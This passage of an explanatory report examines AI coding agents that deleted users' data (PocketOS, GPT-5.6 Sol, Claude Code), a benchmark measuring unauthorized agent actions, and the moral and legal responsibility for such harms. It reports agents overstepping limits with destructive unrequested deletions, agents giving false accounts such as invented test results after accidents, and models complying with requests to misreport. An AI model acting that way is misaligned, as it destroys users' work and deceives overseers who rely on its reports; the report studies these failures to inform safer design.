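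Crane blamed Cursor, whose safeguards had not stopped the agent, and Railway, whose interface accepted a destructive request without requiring confirmation. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, agreed that this should not have been possible. The company recovered the data and changed the interface to delay such deletions. Other programmers blamed Crane for leaving a powerful token where an agent could read it. Crane replied that he had not known how much the token allowed.

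When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. It also listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive actions that nobody had requested. By that account, the agent guessed wrongly at what would be acceptable and disregarded a clear instruction, so the case fits two of the five categories. Railway's interface followed its instructions literally by carrying out a deletion request that came with a valid token, but the model certainly did not.

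### GPT-5.6 and the home folder

In July 2026, several developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files. In one case, according to the AI Incident Database, a second agent reviewing the work misread a variable and began to erase the developer Matt Shumer's personal folder. Shumer stopped it only after it had done considerable damage.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained the cause in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes. A variable called $HOME stores the location of the user's personal folder. The model tried to point this variable at a temporary folder and then, in what Sottiaux called "an honest mistake", deleted the user's personal folder. Most of the cases OpenAI investigated came from people who had given Codex full access, with no sandbox and without auto review, a feature that checks for risky actions and blocks them.

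This was an error of execution. The agent correctly decided to use a temporary folder but misjudged which folder its command would delete. A clearer request from the user would not have prevented this. Claude made a similar mistake, described in Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. A test correctly marked the home folder as dangerous to delete, but the clean-up step then used the same variable name and deleted the folder.

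Users choose whether to run Codex with full access and without those protections, so that part of the explanation could be read as blaming them. But Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that Sottiaux also said the model should not behave this way even when someone deliberately runs it without protection. OpenAI promised to steer users towards safer settings and to add safeguards to the harness. By August, Codex was checking the target of every deletion command before running it, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026). That check does not require a better model, so OpenAI could presumably have added it earlier.

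The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* links the deletions to a warning in the model's system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. OpenAI wrote there that misbehaviour in coding work came partly from "interpreting user instructions too permissively", as if anything not explicitly forbidden were allowed. This is a different failure from following instructions too literally. In one internal case, a user authorized the deletion of three virtual machines, which are simulated computers on a server. GPT-5.6 Sol could not find those names where it looked. A strictly literal model would have reported that it could not find them, but Sol chose three other machines, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working copies of code. It later admitted that unsaved work on one of them might be gone.

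OpenAI also compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 by having both models continue the same recorded internal sessions. The newer model more often did things that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, although the rate was low for both. OpenAI suspects this is partly because the newer model is more persistent, and it saw stronger effects when the system prompt urged the model to keep going. A deployer who adds "don't give up" to a prompt may therefore encourage the model to work around its limits.

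| Incident | What the model did | Harness and permissions | User approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro | Chose to delete and rebuild | The engineer's role allowed it | No second person had to agree |
| Yue's inbox | Deleted mail without the go-ahead | Compaction probably removed the rule, and deletion was possible | Yue had withheld it, but nothing enforced that |
| PocketOS | Guessed that only test data would go | A token for web addresses also allowed deletion | Railway asked for no confirmation |
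| GPT-5.6 | Deleted the wrong folder | No sandbox or auto review | Full access made it unnecessary |

In every row, tighter permissions or an enforced approval step would probably have prevented the loss even if the model had made the same mistake. Amazon could have put these safeguards in place in its own case, Yue could have done so in hers, and both Crane and Railway could have done so at PocketOS.

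### How often agents exceed their authority

A handful of incidents can't show how common such behaviour is. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), mainly from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University, tried to measure it under controlled conditions in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and built 286 tasks from them, covering work such as software, travel and finance. For each task, they defined the user's instruction, what would count as finishing, and which specific actions the user had not authorized. The agent could take those actions in the test environment but never needed them to finish the task.

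In one task, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, then reports the correct fix. It would get full marks on a test that scored only the fix.

The researchers ran every task with four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses. Agents took an unauthorized action in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. Across the 24 combinations, the rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. For some models, the rate also varied by harness. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

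Greater ability did not make the agents more restrained. They took an unauthorized action in 19.1% of the runs in which they finished the task, almost exactly the overall rate. Raising the reasoning effort barely changed the overall rate, from 19.3% to 19.1%.

The researchers also found that agents overstepped more often under ordinary workplace pressure than when attacked with a hidden malicious instruction. Across 87 pairs of tasks comparing the two, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under attack. Developers may have trained models more thoroughly to resist attackers than to respect the limits of an everyday request.

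Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, effort and type of work. However, they did not randomly assign agents to ask, so agents may have asked more often on tasks where they were less likely to overstep. The simulated user also always answered and refused any improper proposal, whereas a real user might be asleep or approve everything. Asking also helps only if the agent does it before the harmful step, and some models in AGENTABSTAIN cancelled a flight before asking.

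The researchers built the tasks from situations that had already led agents astray, so the 19.2% is not an estimate of how often everyday requests end this way. The figure may also miss some unauthorized actions, because the researchers counted only those on each task's list. An AI model judged the runs, and a human who checked 100 of them agreed with its verdict on authorization in 97. Each task had a five-minute limit, so the results reveal little about rules that disappear during a long session like Yue's.

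Most of these failures are the opposite of literal-mindedness. The agent in the forum task understood what the user wanted but inferred a permission the user had not given. In its published principles, OpenAI tells models to interpret intentions generously and permissions narrowly, and this test suggests agents are considerably better at the first than the second.

### What public reports leave out

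People post about an agent when it wipes a disk but rarely when it asks a sensible question and waits, so collections of reports cannot give a failure rate or rank products. Zhong and colleagues found 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about Codex, but nobody can tell which was safer without knowing how many sessions each product ran. Most of the reports came from GitHub, so they overrepresent programmers, who know how to describe a fault and where to post it, while an office worker who loses a folder may never learn that an agent deleted it.

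Many accounts come from only one side. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* retells a Reddit post by a developer who had told Claude Code to work on copies and leave the original files alone. The test folder contained links that looked like ordinary folders but pointed to the originals. The agent followed the links while cleaning up and deleted about 48,000 live files in under two minutes. Other users mostly blamed the developer for having no proper backup. The post has since disappeared, so readers can't check the article against it, and nobody else has confirmed the story. It is plausible and would be a clear example of an execution error, but it is weak evidence of how often such errors happen.

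Companies' accounts are one-sided too. Amazon sells Kiro and OpenAI sells Codex, and a company that may face a legal claim has good reason to be careful about what it admits. Their explanations can still be useful when outsiders can test them. Outsiders can try to reproduce the $HOME error, for example, but they can't inspect the permissions of the Amazon engineer's role.

The agent's own explanation of an accident is often the most quoted account and the least reliable. When users ask the agent why it did what it did, it writes a fluent admission of fault. The model composes this from the text of the session, including the user's angry question, and has no separate memory of what led it to act. Models also learn from people's ratings, and people tend to like an apology that agrees with them. Zhong and colleagues quote an agent that explained its disregard of an instruction by saying it gets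 "focused on solving the problem" and skips checking the rules. This may only be an imitation of how a tired employee would explain a mistake. In 11% of the reports that recorded a reaction, the agent said something false, such as inventing test results or steps for recovering the data.

A confession is still useful for checkable facts, such as which command the agent ran. Railway's records can be used to check the PocketOS agent's statement that it sent a deletion request, but not its statement that it "guessed". The reasoning a model writes before it acts, which OpenAI's monitors read, is better evidence of why it acted, although it too can be incomplete.

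The best evidence is a complete log of the instruction, the text the model had at each step, the tool calls, the permissions and the approvals. With a log from Yue's session, an investigator could see whether the model's text still included the rule when the deletions began, and at what point the stop messages reached the model. Amazon probably has much of this for Kiro, since it wrote an internal review of the outage, but the public still does not know what the engineer asked Kiro to do.

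## Who is morally responsible

With a complete log, an investigator could establish who did what before a deletion, but someone would still have to decide who deserves blame for it. Most philosophers hold that people are morally responsible for a harm only if they meet two conditions, which Kiener (2025) calls the control condition and the epistemic condition. The control condition is that they could have acted differently and so prevented the harm or made it less likely. The epistemic condition is that they knew what they were risking or could reasonably have found out. A driver who reverses a van without checking the mirrors meets the epistemic condition even if they don't know there is a cyclist behind it, because they should have looked.

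Both conditions come in degrees, and several people may partly meet them. Varying one fact at a time in an invented case shows whose responsibility changes.

### "Free up disk space"

Suppose the archivist's scanner stops saving pictures because the museum's shared drive is full. The archivist tells the agent to "free up disk space". The agent finds a large folder called "tmp_0412", assumes from the name that it holds temporary files, and permanently deletes it without looking inside. The folder contained the only backups of the museum's catalogue. The museum normally keeps its backups on a separate disk that the agent cannot reach. That disk had failed a week earlier, and the backup program had switched to the shared drive. The program's warning email went to the IT manager's spam folder. The next night the catalogue's database fails, and the museum loses twenty years of descriptions.

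The archivist is the operator, and the museum, acting through its IT manager, is the deployer. One developer supplied both the model and the harness.

| | Control | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Archivist | Could have named the files to delete | Had no reason to think the drive held backups |
| IT manager | Decided what the agent could delete | Reasonably believed the backups were on another disk |
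| Developer | Let the agent delete permanently without asking | Knew that agents sometimes misjudge folders, but knew nothing about this museum |

The archivist is almost blameless. The IT manager is a little to blame, because checking backups monthly is ordinary good practice. The developer is harder to judge, because it could easily have made the agent move unfamiliar folders somewhere safe instead of deleting them, but it knew about the danger only in general terms.

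Suppose the agent first warned the archivist that the folder contained catalogue backups and that the deletion was permanent. The archivist then had the missing knowledge and is largely responsible for approving the deletion. But if the warning was only "Remove tmp_0412?" and was the thirtieth such request that afternoon, the archivist learned almost nothing from it. In that case, the warning's designers are more to blame than the archivist, because they could have predicted approval fatigue.

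Suppose instead that there was no warning but the default had changed. When the IT manager tested the agent, it kept unwanted files in a holding folder for 30 days. A later update made deletions permanent, and the developer mentioned this only near the end of its release notes. The IT manager had reasonably relied on the holding folder, so most of the responsibility moves to the developer. If the developer had emailed the IT manager a month earlier and offered a setting that restored the old behaviour, much of the responsibility would move back to the museum.

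In a third version, the backup disk never failed, but the IT manager had given the agent an administrator account because that was quicker to set up. The agent emptied the backup disk along with everything else. The IT manager knew what was on that disk and could have blocked the agent's access to it, so the museum is mainly responsible. If the developer's installer required an administrator account, the developer shares the blame.

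In every version, the archivist typed the same four words and the museum lost the same records, so the instruction and the damage aren't enough to settle who was at fault. Luck also plays a part, because if the database had kept working for another day, the IT manager might have made new backups and nobody would have asked who was to blame. Philosophers call this moral luck, and they disagree about whether it should affect how much blame a careless person deserves.

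### The responsibility gap

In the original version of the case, nobody clearly meets both conditions. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn would make such cases common.

He starts from the usual rule for machines, which is that the operator is responsible for what a machine does unless it fails to work as the manufacturer specified, in which case the manufacturer is responsible. The operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing how the machine should behave. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. People who burn down their house with an ordinary candle are responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

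A machine that learns does not fit this rule. Matthias imagines an office lift that adjusts itself to the building's traffic. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which makes the executive miss a meeting, at great cost. The executive did nothing wrong. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and that a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. On this view the mistake is not a defect, and nobody had enough control to be responsible for it. Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines, so it has to find a way to deal with this gap in responsibility.

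His argument applies to agents for a slightly different reason. An agent's model usually stays the same between updates, so the developer can test it before release, whereas the lift's manufacturer could not test settings the lift had not yet learned. But no manual could list which folders the agent will delete when somebody types "free up disk space", because that depends on the drive's contents and on a model whose behaviour nobody wrote line by line.

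The argument is weakest on statistics. Matthias says that knowing how well 97% of lifts perform is no use for deciding responsibility, because it doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will work. But suppose one cleanup request in 10,000 destroys something irreplaceable, and customers make a million requests a day. The developer can predict about a hundred such losses a day, even though it can't predict which customers will suffer them. That knowledge is enough to make it responsible for choosing permanent deletion over a holding folder. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, which says the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without properly advertising the dangers.

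This leaves a smaller gap than the one he described. Somebody is responsible for exposing customers to the risk, even if nobody is responsible for the loss of this particular folder in the way that a person who deleted it would be.

### Those who deny the gap, and those who accept it

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman distinguishes writers who doubt that responsibility gaps exist from those who think they do, some of whom see little reason to worry about them. Himmelreich (2019), one of the doubters, examines autonomous weapons. The argument for a gap in this case assumes that commanders have no control over whether the weapon inflicts harm. Himmelreich rejects that assumption and argues that commanders can be morally responsible because they are in command.

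The museum's IT manager is in a similar position. The manager has no say in which folder the agent picks, but decides whether it runs and on which drives. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody had control, but a weaker answer to the claim that nobody had knowledge. A commander who sends out a weapon usually knows that it may kill someone, whereas the IT manager had good reason to believe that the agent could not reach any backups.

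Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), rejects the assumption that technology creates a responsibility gap. He treats responsibility as a flexible practice that people can extend to new technologies. When something goes wrong, people look for someone to punish, but they also expect explanations, apologies and changes. The IT manager can owe colleagues all three without having been reckless. But readers who want to know who deserves blame for the loss may feel that Tigard hasn't answered their question.

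Kiener goes further and argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm. This fits the version with the administrator account well, because both the museum and the developer could have prevented the loss. Blaming one party need not reduce the blame the others deserve, just as two people who each leave a gate unlocked can both be fully to blame when the dog escapes.

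Other writers accept that gaps exist but do not think they are always bad. Simpson and Müller compare AI failures with the collapse of a bridge. If the engineers took every reasonable precaution and kept the risk as low as the technology allowed, a collapse may be nobody's fault, and society tolerates that. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that bridge engineers have settled standards of care, while those for AI are still disputed. They also worry that "as low as the technology allows" leaves the decision to the engineers. In the museum's case, a holding folder is cheap and well understood, so the developer would struggle to argue that it took every reasonable precaution.

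Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, such as deciding which of two patients gets the last hospital bed, every option wrongs someone, and letting a machine decide can spare a person the guilt. This argument does not excuse the loss of the catalogue, because nobody faced a tragic choice over it.

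### Many hands

Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996), published eight years before Matthias wrote, describes four barriers to holding people accountable for computer failures, none of which requires a machine that learns. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues explain in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) that she took her account of blame from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it by acting in a faulty way. Her barriers make it hard to establish that someone caused the harm or was at fault, or they let people avoid the consequences.

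The first barrier to assigning responsibility is the problem of many hands. When dozens of people contribute to a product, it is hard to say whose contribution caused the harm. Developers can also call an error a "bug", implying that all software has bugs and nobody could have avoided this one. People can blame the computer itself. And companies can claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for what it does in their terms of service.

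When many people work on a system, the person who knows about a problem can also be different from the person who can fix it. Suppose a support engineer at the developer noticed that the agent treats any folder whose name begins with "tmp" as rubbish, and filed a report. The engineer had no power to change this default, and the product manager who chose it never saw the report. Neither employee looks very blameworthy alone, but the company does, because it could have made sure that such reports reached the people who choose defaults.

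Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), make a related criticism of Matthias. Bureaucracies and corporations produced gaps of this kind long before AI did. They also argue that he described only one of four gaps:

- A culpability gap exists when nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm. This is the gap Matthias had in mind.
- A moral accountability gap exists when the people involved cannot explain to each other what happened or what part they played in it.
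- A public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body.
- An active responsibility gap exists when people fail to see that preventing a harm is their job, or lack the ability or motivation to do it.

The lost catalogue could involve all four. If the museum belongs to a city, residents who donated their family photographs may ask the council why the records are gone. The council may have no answer, because the IT manager does not know why the agent mistook the folder for leftover files and the developer treats its software as a trade secret. An insurance payment would not explain the loss to the residents. A complete log might, but it would not have made anyone check the backups beforehand.

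Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distrust any single remedy, including laws that compensate victims without finding fault. They favour designing the whole arrangement of people and machines for "meaningful human control". Among other things, this requires that, for each significant action the system takes, at least one person involved in its design or use understands what the system can and cannot do and knows that others may hold them to account for that action.

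An organisation could pretend to meet this requirement by having the archivist sign a form accepting responsibility for everything the agent does. The archivist would then know about the role, but would not understand the agent any better or have any more power over it.

### The person nearest the machine

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish uses the title term for cases where people hold the human operator of an automated system responsible for something the operator had limited control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that an operator can absorb blame in the same way, which protects the technology's reputation.

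One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident far worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so they had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had known for weeks that a filter kept clogging and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Within two weeks of the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

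Elish finds a similar pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilots a specified time to take over. If the pilots then fail, they are the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned. But research on automation shows that people are bad at taking over suddenly, partly because their skills fade while the machine does the work.

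In the third case, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software failed to recognize her correctly, and Uber's system had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking. The safety driver was looking down. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Prosecutors later cleared the company of criminal liability, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

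Elish selected these cases, so they cannot show how often operators take more blame than they deserve. She accepts that the Three Mile Island operators made serious mistakes. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Newspapers and lawsuits blamed the machine and its manufacturer, not the technicians. Elish suggests that this was partly because the facts emerged slowly, after investigators had traced the fault, and partly because the technicians could not see that anything was wrong. The Cali jury, after weeks of evidence, also held others responsible besides the pilots. Operators are probably most at risk of unfair blame in the first days after an accident, when a company can blame "user error", as Amazon did for the Kiro outage, before outsiders know much else.

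An essay on AIhub adds that the person in the crumple zone also does unnoticed work before anything goes wrong. An archivist who spends months catching an agent's small mistakes makes the agent look reliable. The museum may then give the agent more freedom, and when a mistake gets through, the agent's good record makes the archivist seem at fault.

### Does literal obedience narrow the gap?

Under Matthias's rule, responsibility seems easy to assign when a machine is literal. If the machine follows its instruction exactly, the operator can predict what it will do and so has both control and knowledge. The archivist who typed "delete every file with 'draft' in its name" cannot complain that the agent acted unpredictably. An operator has a better excuse when the agent interprets instructions freely, because the agent made part of the decision.

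This is right but incomplete, because an outcome can follow from an instruction even if the operator couldn't have foreseen it. The pilots on the flight to Cali did not know what their computer's database contained, and the archivist may not have known that "Draft horses, 1911" existed. Literal obedience therefore makes operators responsible only for results they could have worked out, and it doesn't give them the facts they need to do so.

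Literal obedience also doesn't settle who is responsible when the instruction is underspecified. "Free up disk space", for example, doesn't specify what to delete, so that choice has to come from the model and its training.

It is also risky to assume that blame is easy to assign when a machine follows its instructions literally. In two of Elish's main examples, Three Mile Island and Air France 447, the automation largely worked as its designers intended, which made the human operators seem at fault. An agent that follows its instruction to the letter likewise makes the person who gave it seem at fault. But a developer decides how literal its model is, and a developer that knows people give short, careless orders can foresee what a very literal model will do with them.

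### Can the system itself be at fault?

In the original version of the disk-space case, the agent came closer than any of the people to meeting both conditions. It could have checked the folder's contents, and it made the final choice to delete. It could also have explained, if asked, why nobody should delete an only backup. If a human assistant had done the same, the museum would blame the assistant. Users already tell agents off, and this sometimes improves what the agent does next, which is one purpose of blame. Someone who takes Tigard's view that responsibility is a flexible practice could see this as the practice starting to include AI agents.

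The case against blaming the agent is that blame, besides changing behaviour, is addressed to someone who can care about the harm, answer for it and make amends. As far as anyone can tell, an agent loses nothing when its user is angry, and its apology is text generated to fit the conversation. Elish argues that society cannot hold non-human entities accountable in ways that serve justice. Nissenbaum's warning about scapegoats also applies, since a company might like to blame an agent that cannot sue, resign or tell a journalist who chose the default.

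The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes a dispute over whether only humans can be morally responsible. Future systems may make that question harder. For present agents, it is more useful to distinguish a faulty action from a blameworthy agent, since "at fault" can suggest both. The agent's action was faulty because it fell below what a competent assistant would do, but it does not follow that the agent deserves blame. A faulty action is a reason to ask who trained the agent, who tested it and who gave it the power to delete. Those questions would remain even if the agent were blameworthy, just as a manager who sends an untrained assistant into the server room is responsible for that decision however careless the assistant was.

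### How people assign blame

Psychologists can measure how people assign blame, but not how they should. Awad and Levine (2020) asked Americans to judge imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. In the main comparisons, each car had two drivers, one who drove and a second who monitored and could override the first. Either could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the first driver was on a safe course and the second swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the first driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second did nothing. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death.

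When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver far more than the other, whether it was a human or a machine. The difference was about 64 points in the first study, which had 786 participants. When both made mistakes, the human's blame ratings were about 17 points higher than the machine's. Machines also received less blame for the same driving when their partner was human. They averaged 68 points when paired with another machine, 57 when driving with a human monitor, and 53 when monitoring a human driver.

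Later studies found a difference in the same direction, but its size varied widely. It was about 11 points when participants read realistic newspaper articles, but only 2.6 points when the researchers repeated that study with a nationally representative sample of 2,000. Awad and Levine warn that juries may be too lenient towards manufacturers of cars that share control with a driver, but the 2.6-point difference suggests only a slight leaning, which a good lawyer or a vivid detail could easily outweigh. The studies also used imaginary crashes, and a driver who fails to brake is in a different position from an operator who types an instruction.

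Even a large difference would not show that humans deserve more blame. The machine drove no better when its partner was human, so the lower rating cannot reflect anything it did. The rating might be defensible if manufacturers could reasonably rely on a human monitor to catch mistakes, but the research on sudden takeovers casts doubt on whether people can do that job. We also don't know what participants meant by blaming a car. They gave similar ratings to the car and the company that made it, so some may have had the company in mind. Others may have meant only that the car caused the harm, as people blame a forest fire for driving residents from their homes.

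### Vague instructions as a way to cheat

An operator may leave an instruction vague on purpose. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this with a game in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point reported. The rolls totalled 35 and ten sixes would have totalled 60, so participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying.

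The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. The first group reported the rolls themselves, and the others had a simple program do it. The second group wrote explicit rules for the program, such as "if the roll is 3, report 3". The third group chose whether the program would learn from an honest, partly dishonest or completely dishonest set of example reports. The fourth group set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

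| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing explicit rules | About 75% |
| By choosing training examples | About 50% |
| By setting a goal on a dial | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to deniability. People who cheat by giving explicit rules have to write down the lie, but those who turn a dial towards profit can let the machine produce the false report and avoid feeling like liars.

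Part of the drop comes from the researchers counting only one of the dial's seven positions as honest, so a person who moved it a single notch counted as a partial cheat. However, the main results also held when they compared the reported totals. The stakes were tiny, which may have made cheating seem harmless, but it also means that people cheated for very little gain.

Operators could also be vague when they gave instructions in ordinary language. In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and a machine. They reported asking for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and they asked for no more of it from machines than from humans. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one participant who told the agent to do what it thought was right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad."

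When the instructions asked for complete dishonesty, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 did so 79% of the time. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40% of such instructions across this game and a second one about declaring income for tax, even though refusing cost them money. The most effective remedy was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's message. General reminders about honesty worked much less well on the three newer models. All four models are now old, so the percentages may not describe current ones.

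A human assistant who refuses a dishonest order protects other people from the person who gave it, and one who obeys shares the blame. If a machine obeys and cannot share the blame, the operator and the developer bear more of the responsibility for preventing harm.

The experiments also help separate two kinds of vague instruction. The archivist who typed "free up disk space" had not thought about backups. Someone who turns the dial to "maximize profit" in a game where the only way to earn more is to lie has a good idea of what will happen. The two people differ under the knowledge condition, and vagueness should not excuse the second. An investigator may find it hard to tell them apart, because someone who wanted deniability would write the same sort of instruction as someone in a hurry.

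The designers of the dial also bear some responsibility. The first experiment randomly assigned participants to use the dial or write rules, so the large difference in honesty must have come mostly from the design. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding designs that make it easy for people to claim ignorance of how a machine will interpret their instructions. A developer who knows of this result and still offers such a dial controls the design and knows that it is likely to encourage dishonesty.

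## Who is legally liable

Courts have to decide who pays for a loss even when philosophers disagree about who deserves the blame. They have long experience with cases in which a person does something foolish while carrying out someone else's instructions.

### When a human assistant obeys too literally

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else (the principal) and under the principal's control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute published in 2006, summarizes the US rules. Judges often rely on it, although it isn't legislation.

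Open Casebook's *Agency* (2024) reprints section 2.02, on how far an agent's authority extends. An agent may do what the principal's words and conduct indicate, and whatever is needed to achieve the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning applies. Otherwise the agent must interpret the instruction as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context.

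Suppose the archivist tells a human assistant to "delete every file with 'draft' in its name". The assistant knows that the archivist means unfinished scans, and so has no authority to delete "Draft horses, 1911", even though the wording covers it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) states that agents have a duty to act only within their authority and with the care and competence normal for such work. An assistant who deleted the picture and said "I did exactly what you told me" would have a poor defence and might owe compensation.

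In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a photographer authorizes a business manager to endorse and deposit cheques. A magazine sends a cheque with a line on the back stating that anyone who endorses it releases the magazine from all claims. From what the photographer has said, the manager believes that the job doesn't include making such agreements. Endorsing the cheque fits the literal instruction, but the manager has no authority to give up the photographer's claims.

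The same rule protects agents who sensibly fill gaps in their instructions. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes an employer who hands an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m. and says only that it must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although the postal service would have cost $75. The assistant probably had authority to do so, because the employer stressed urgency and didn't mention cost. The paper also cites an imagined AI agent that is asked to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and buys a plane ticket to Japan. No human assistant could reasonably believe that the employer had agreed to that.

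### Why software has no such duty

Desai and Riedl argue that these rules don't fit software. An agency relationship requires both sides to consent, which a program cannot do. The rules also depend on people wanting to avoid penalties. A human agent who exceeds the principal's authority can lose pay, go without reimbursement or owe damages, but a program has nothing to lose. *AI Agents are not ready* adds that the law assumes one principal and one agent, whereas trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an AI agent does. Kolt (2026) doubts that monitoring can make up for these problems when agents work very fast and nobody can interpret their decisions.

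*Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) quotes the Restatement, which treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On this view, an AI agent is a tool and has no legal duty to interpret an order sensibly.

Under the rules reproduced by the American Law Institute, an employer is liable for an employee's careless acts at work, even if the employer chose and supervised that employee well. The museum therefore has to pay if a museum employee carelessly deletes a customer's picture, but if an AI agent deletes it, the customer generally has to show that some person was careless or that the product was defective. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would narrow this difference by holding people and companies that use AI to objective standards of conduct, regardless of any intent attributed to the software.

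Desai and Riedl think engineers can achieve much of what these duties do. They propose using agency law as a list of harms to design against, and point out that an online shop decides which requests its interface will accept. But an interface protects people only if its owner restricts it, and Railway's interface accepted the deletion at PocketOS. Desai and Riedl also expect that developers can require software to keep its user informed, with little room for it to disobey. That seems optimistic, given how often Zhong and colleagues found agents making false statements after an accident.

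### The person who uses the tool is bound

US law on electronic contracts has treated programs as tools for over 25 years. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Its drafters explain that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results, since "the tool has no independent volition of its own". If a company programs a computer to order goods when stock runs low, the order is the company's act. Two programs can also make a contract that no person knew about, which is explicit in Minnesota's version of the act (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *Automated Transactions*).

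The drafters foresaw that programs might learn from experience and act autonomously, and they left it to the courts to adapt the definitions. For now, a shop whose AI agent sells a coat at half price cannot cancel the sale merely because nobody approved it. It might be able to cancel if the buyer knew the price was a mistake, because the Act leaves most of the law of mistake unchanged.

The Act covers dealings between people who have agreed to do business electronically. It helps settle whether the shop must honour the sale, but not whether the shop can recover its loss from the agent's developer. It does not apply when an agent deletes its own user's files.

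In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information from its chatbot. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low, 2024, *Re: Moffatt v. Air Canada*). It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls it an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools.

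A 2026 dispute about AI shopping agents depended on the same idea. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose browser includes an assistant that can shop for users, under a US law against computer hacking. In March a federal court ordered Perplexity to stop using the assistant on Amazon's site, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set that order aside in August. It reasoned that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help, because the assistant ran in a browser on the user's own machine. The judges did not decide whether the result would change if the AI company had more control.

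The Perplexity case concerned permission to enter a website, so it doesn't settle who pays for an agent's mistakes. Wu wants courts to ask whom the agent was acting for, and to treat the AI company as a separate visitor only if it used the session for its own purposes. Applying this test to losses would favour developers, because an agent that badly misreads an instruction is still acting for its user.

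### Thirteen trades at 250 times the price

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is the most detailed ruling on programs that follow their instructions to an absurd result. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98% of its market-making trades, which keep a market active by ensuring there are always offers to buy and sell. B2C2, a trading firm, used the exchange through a program written mainly by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen.

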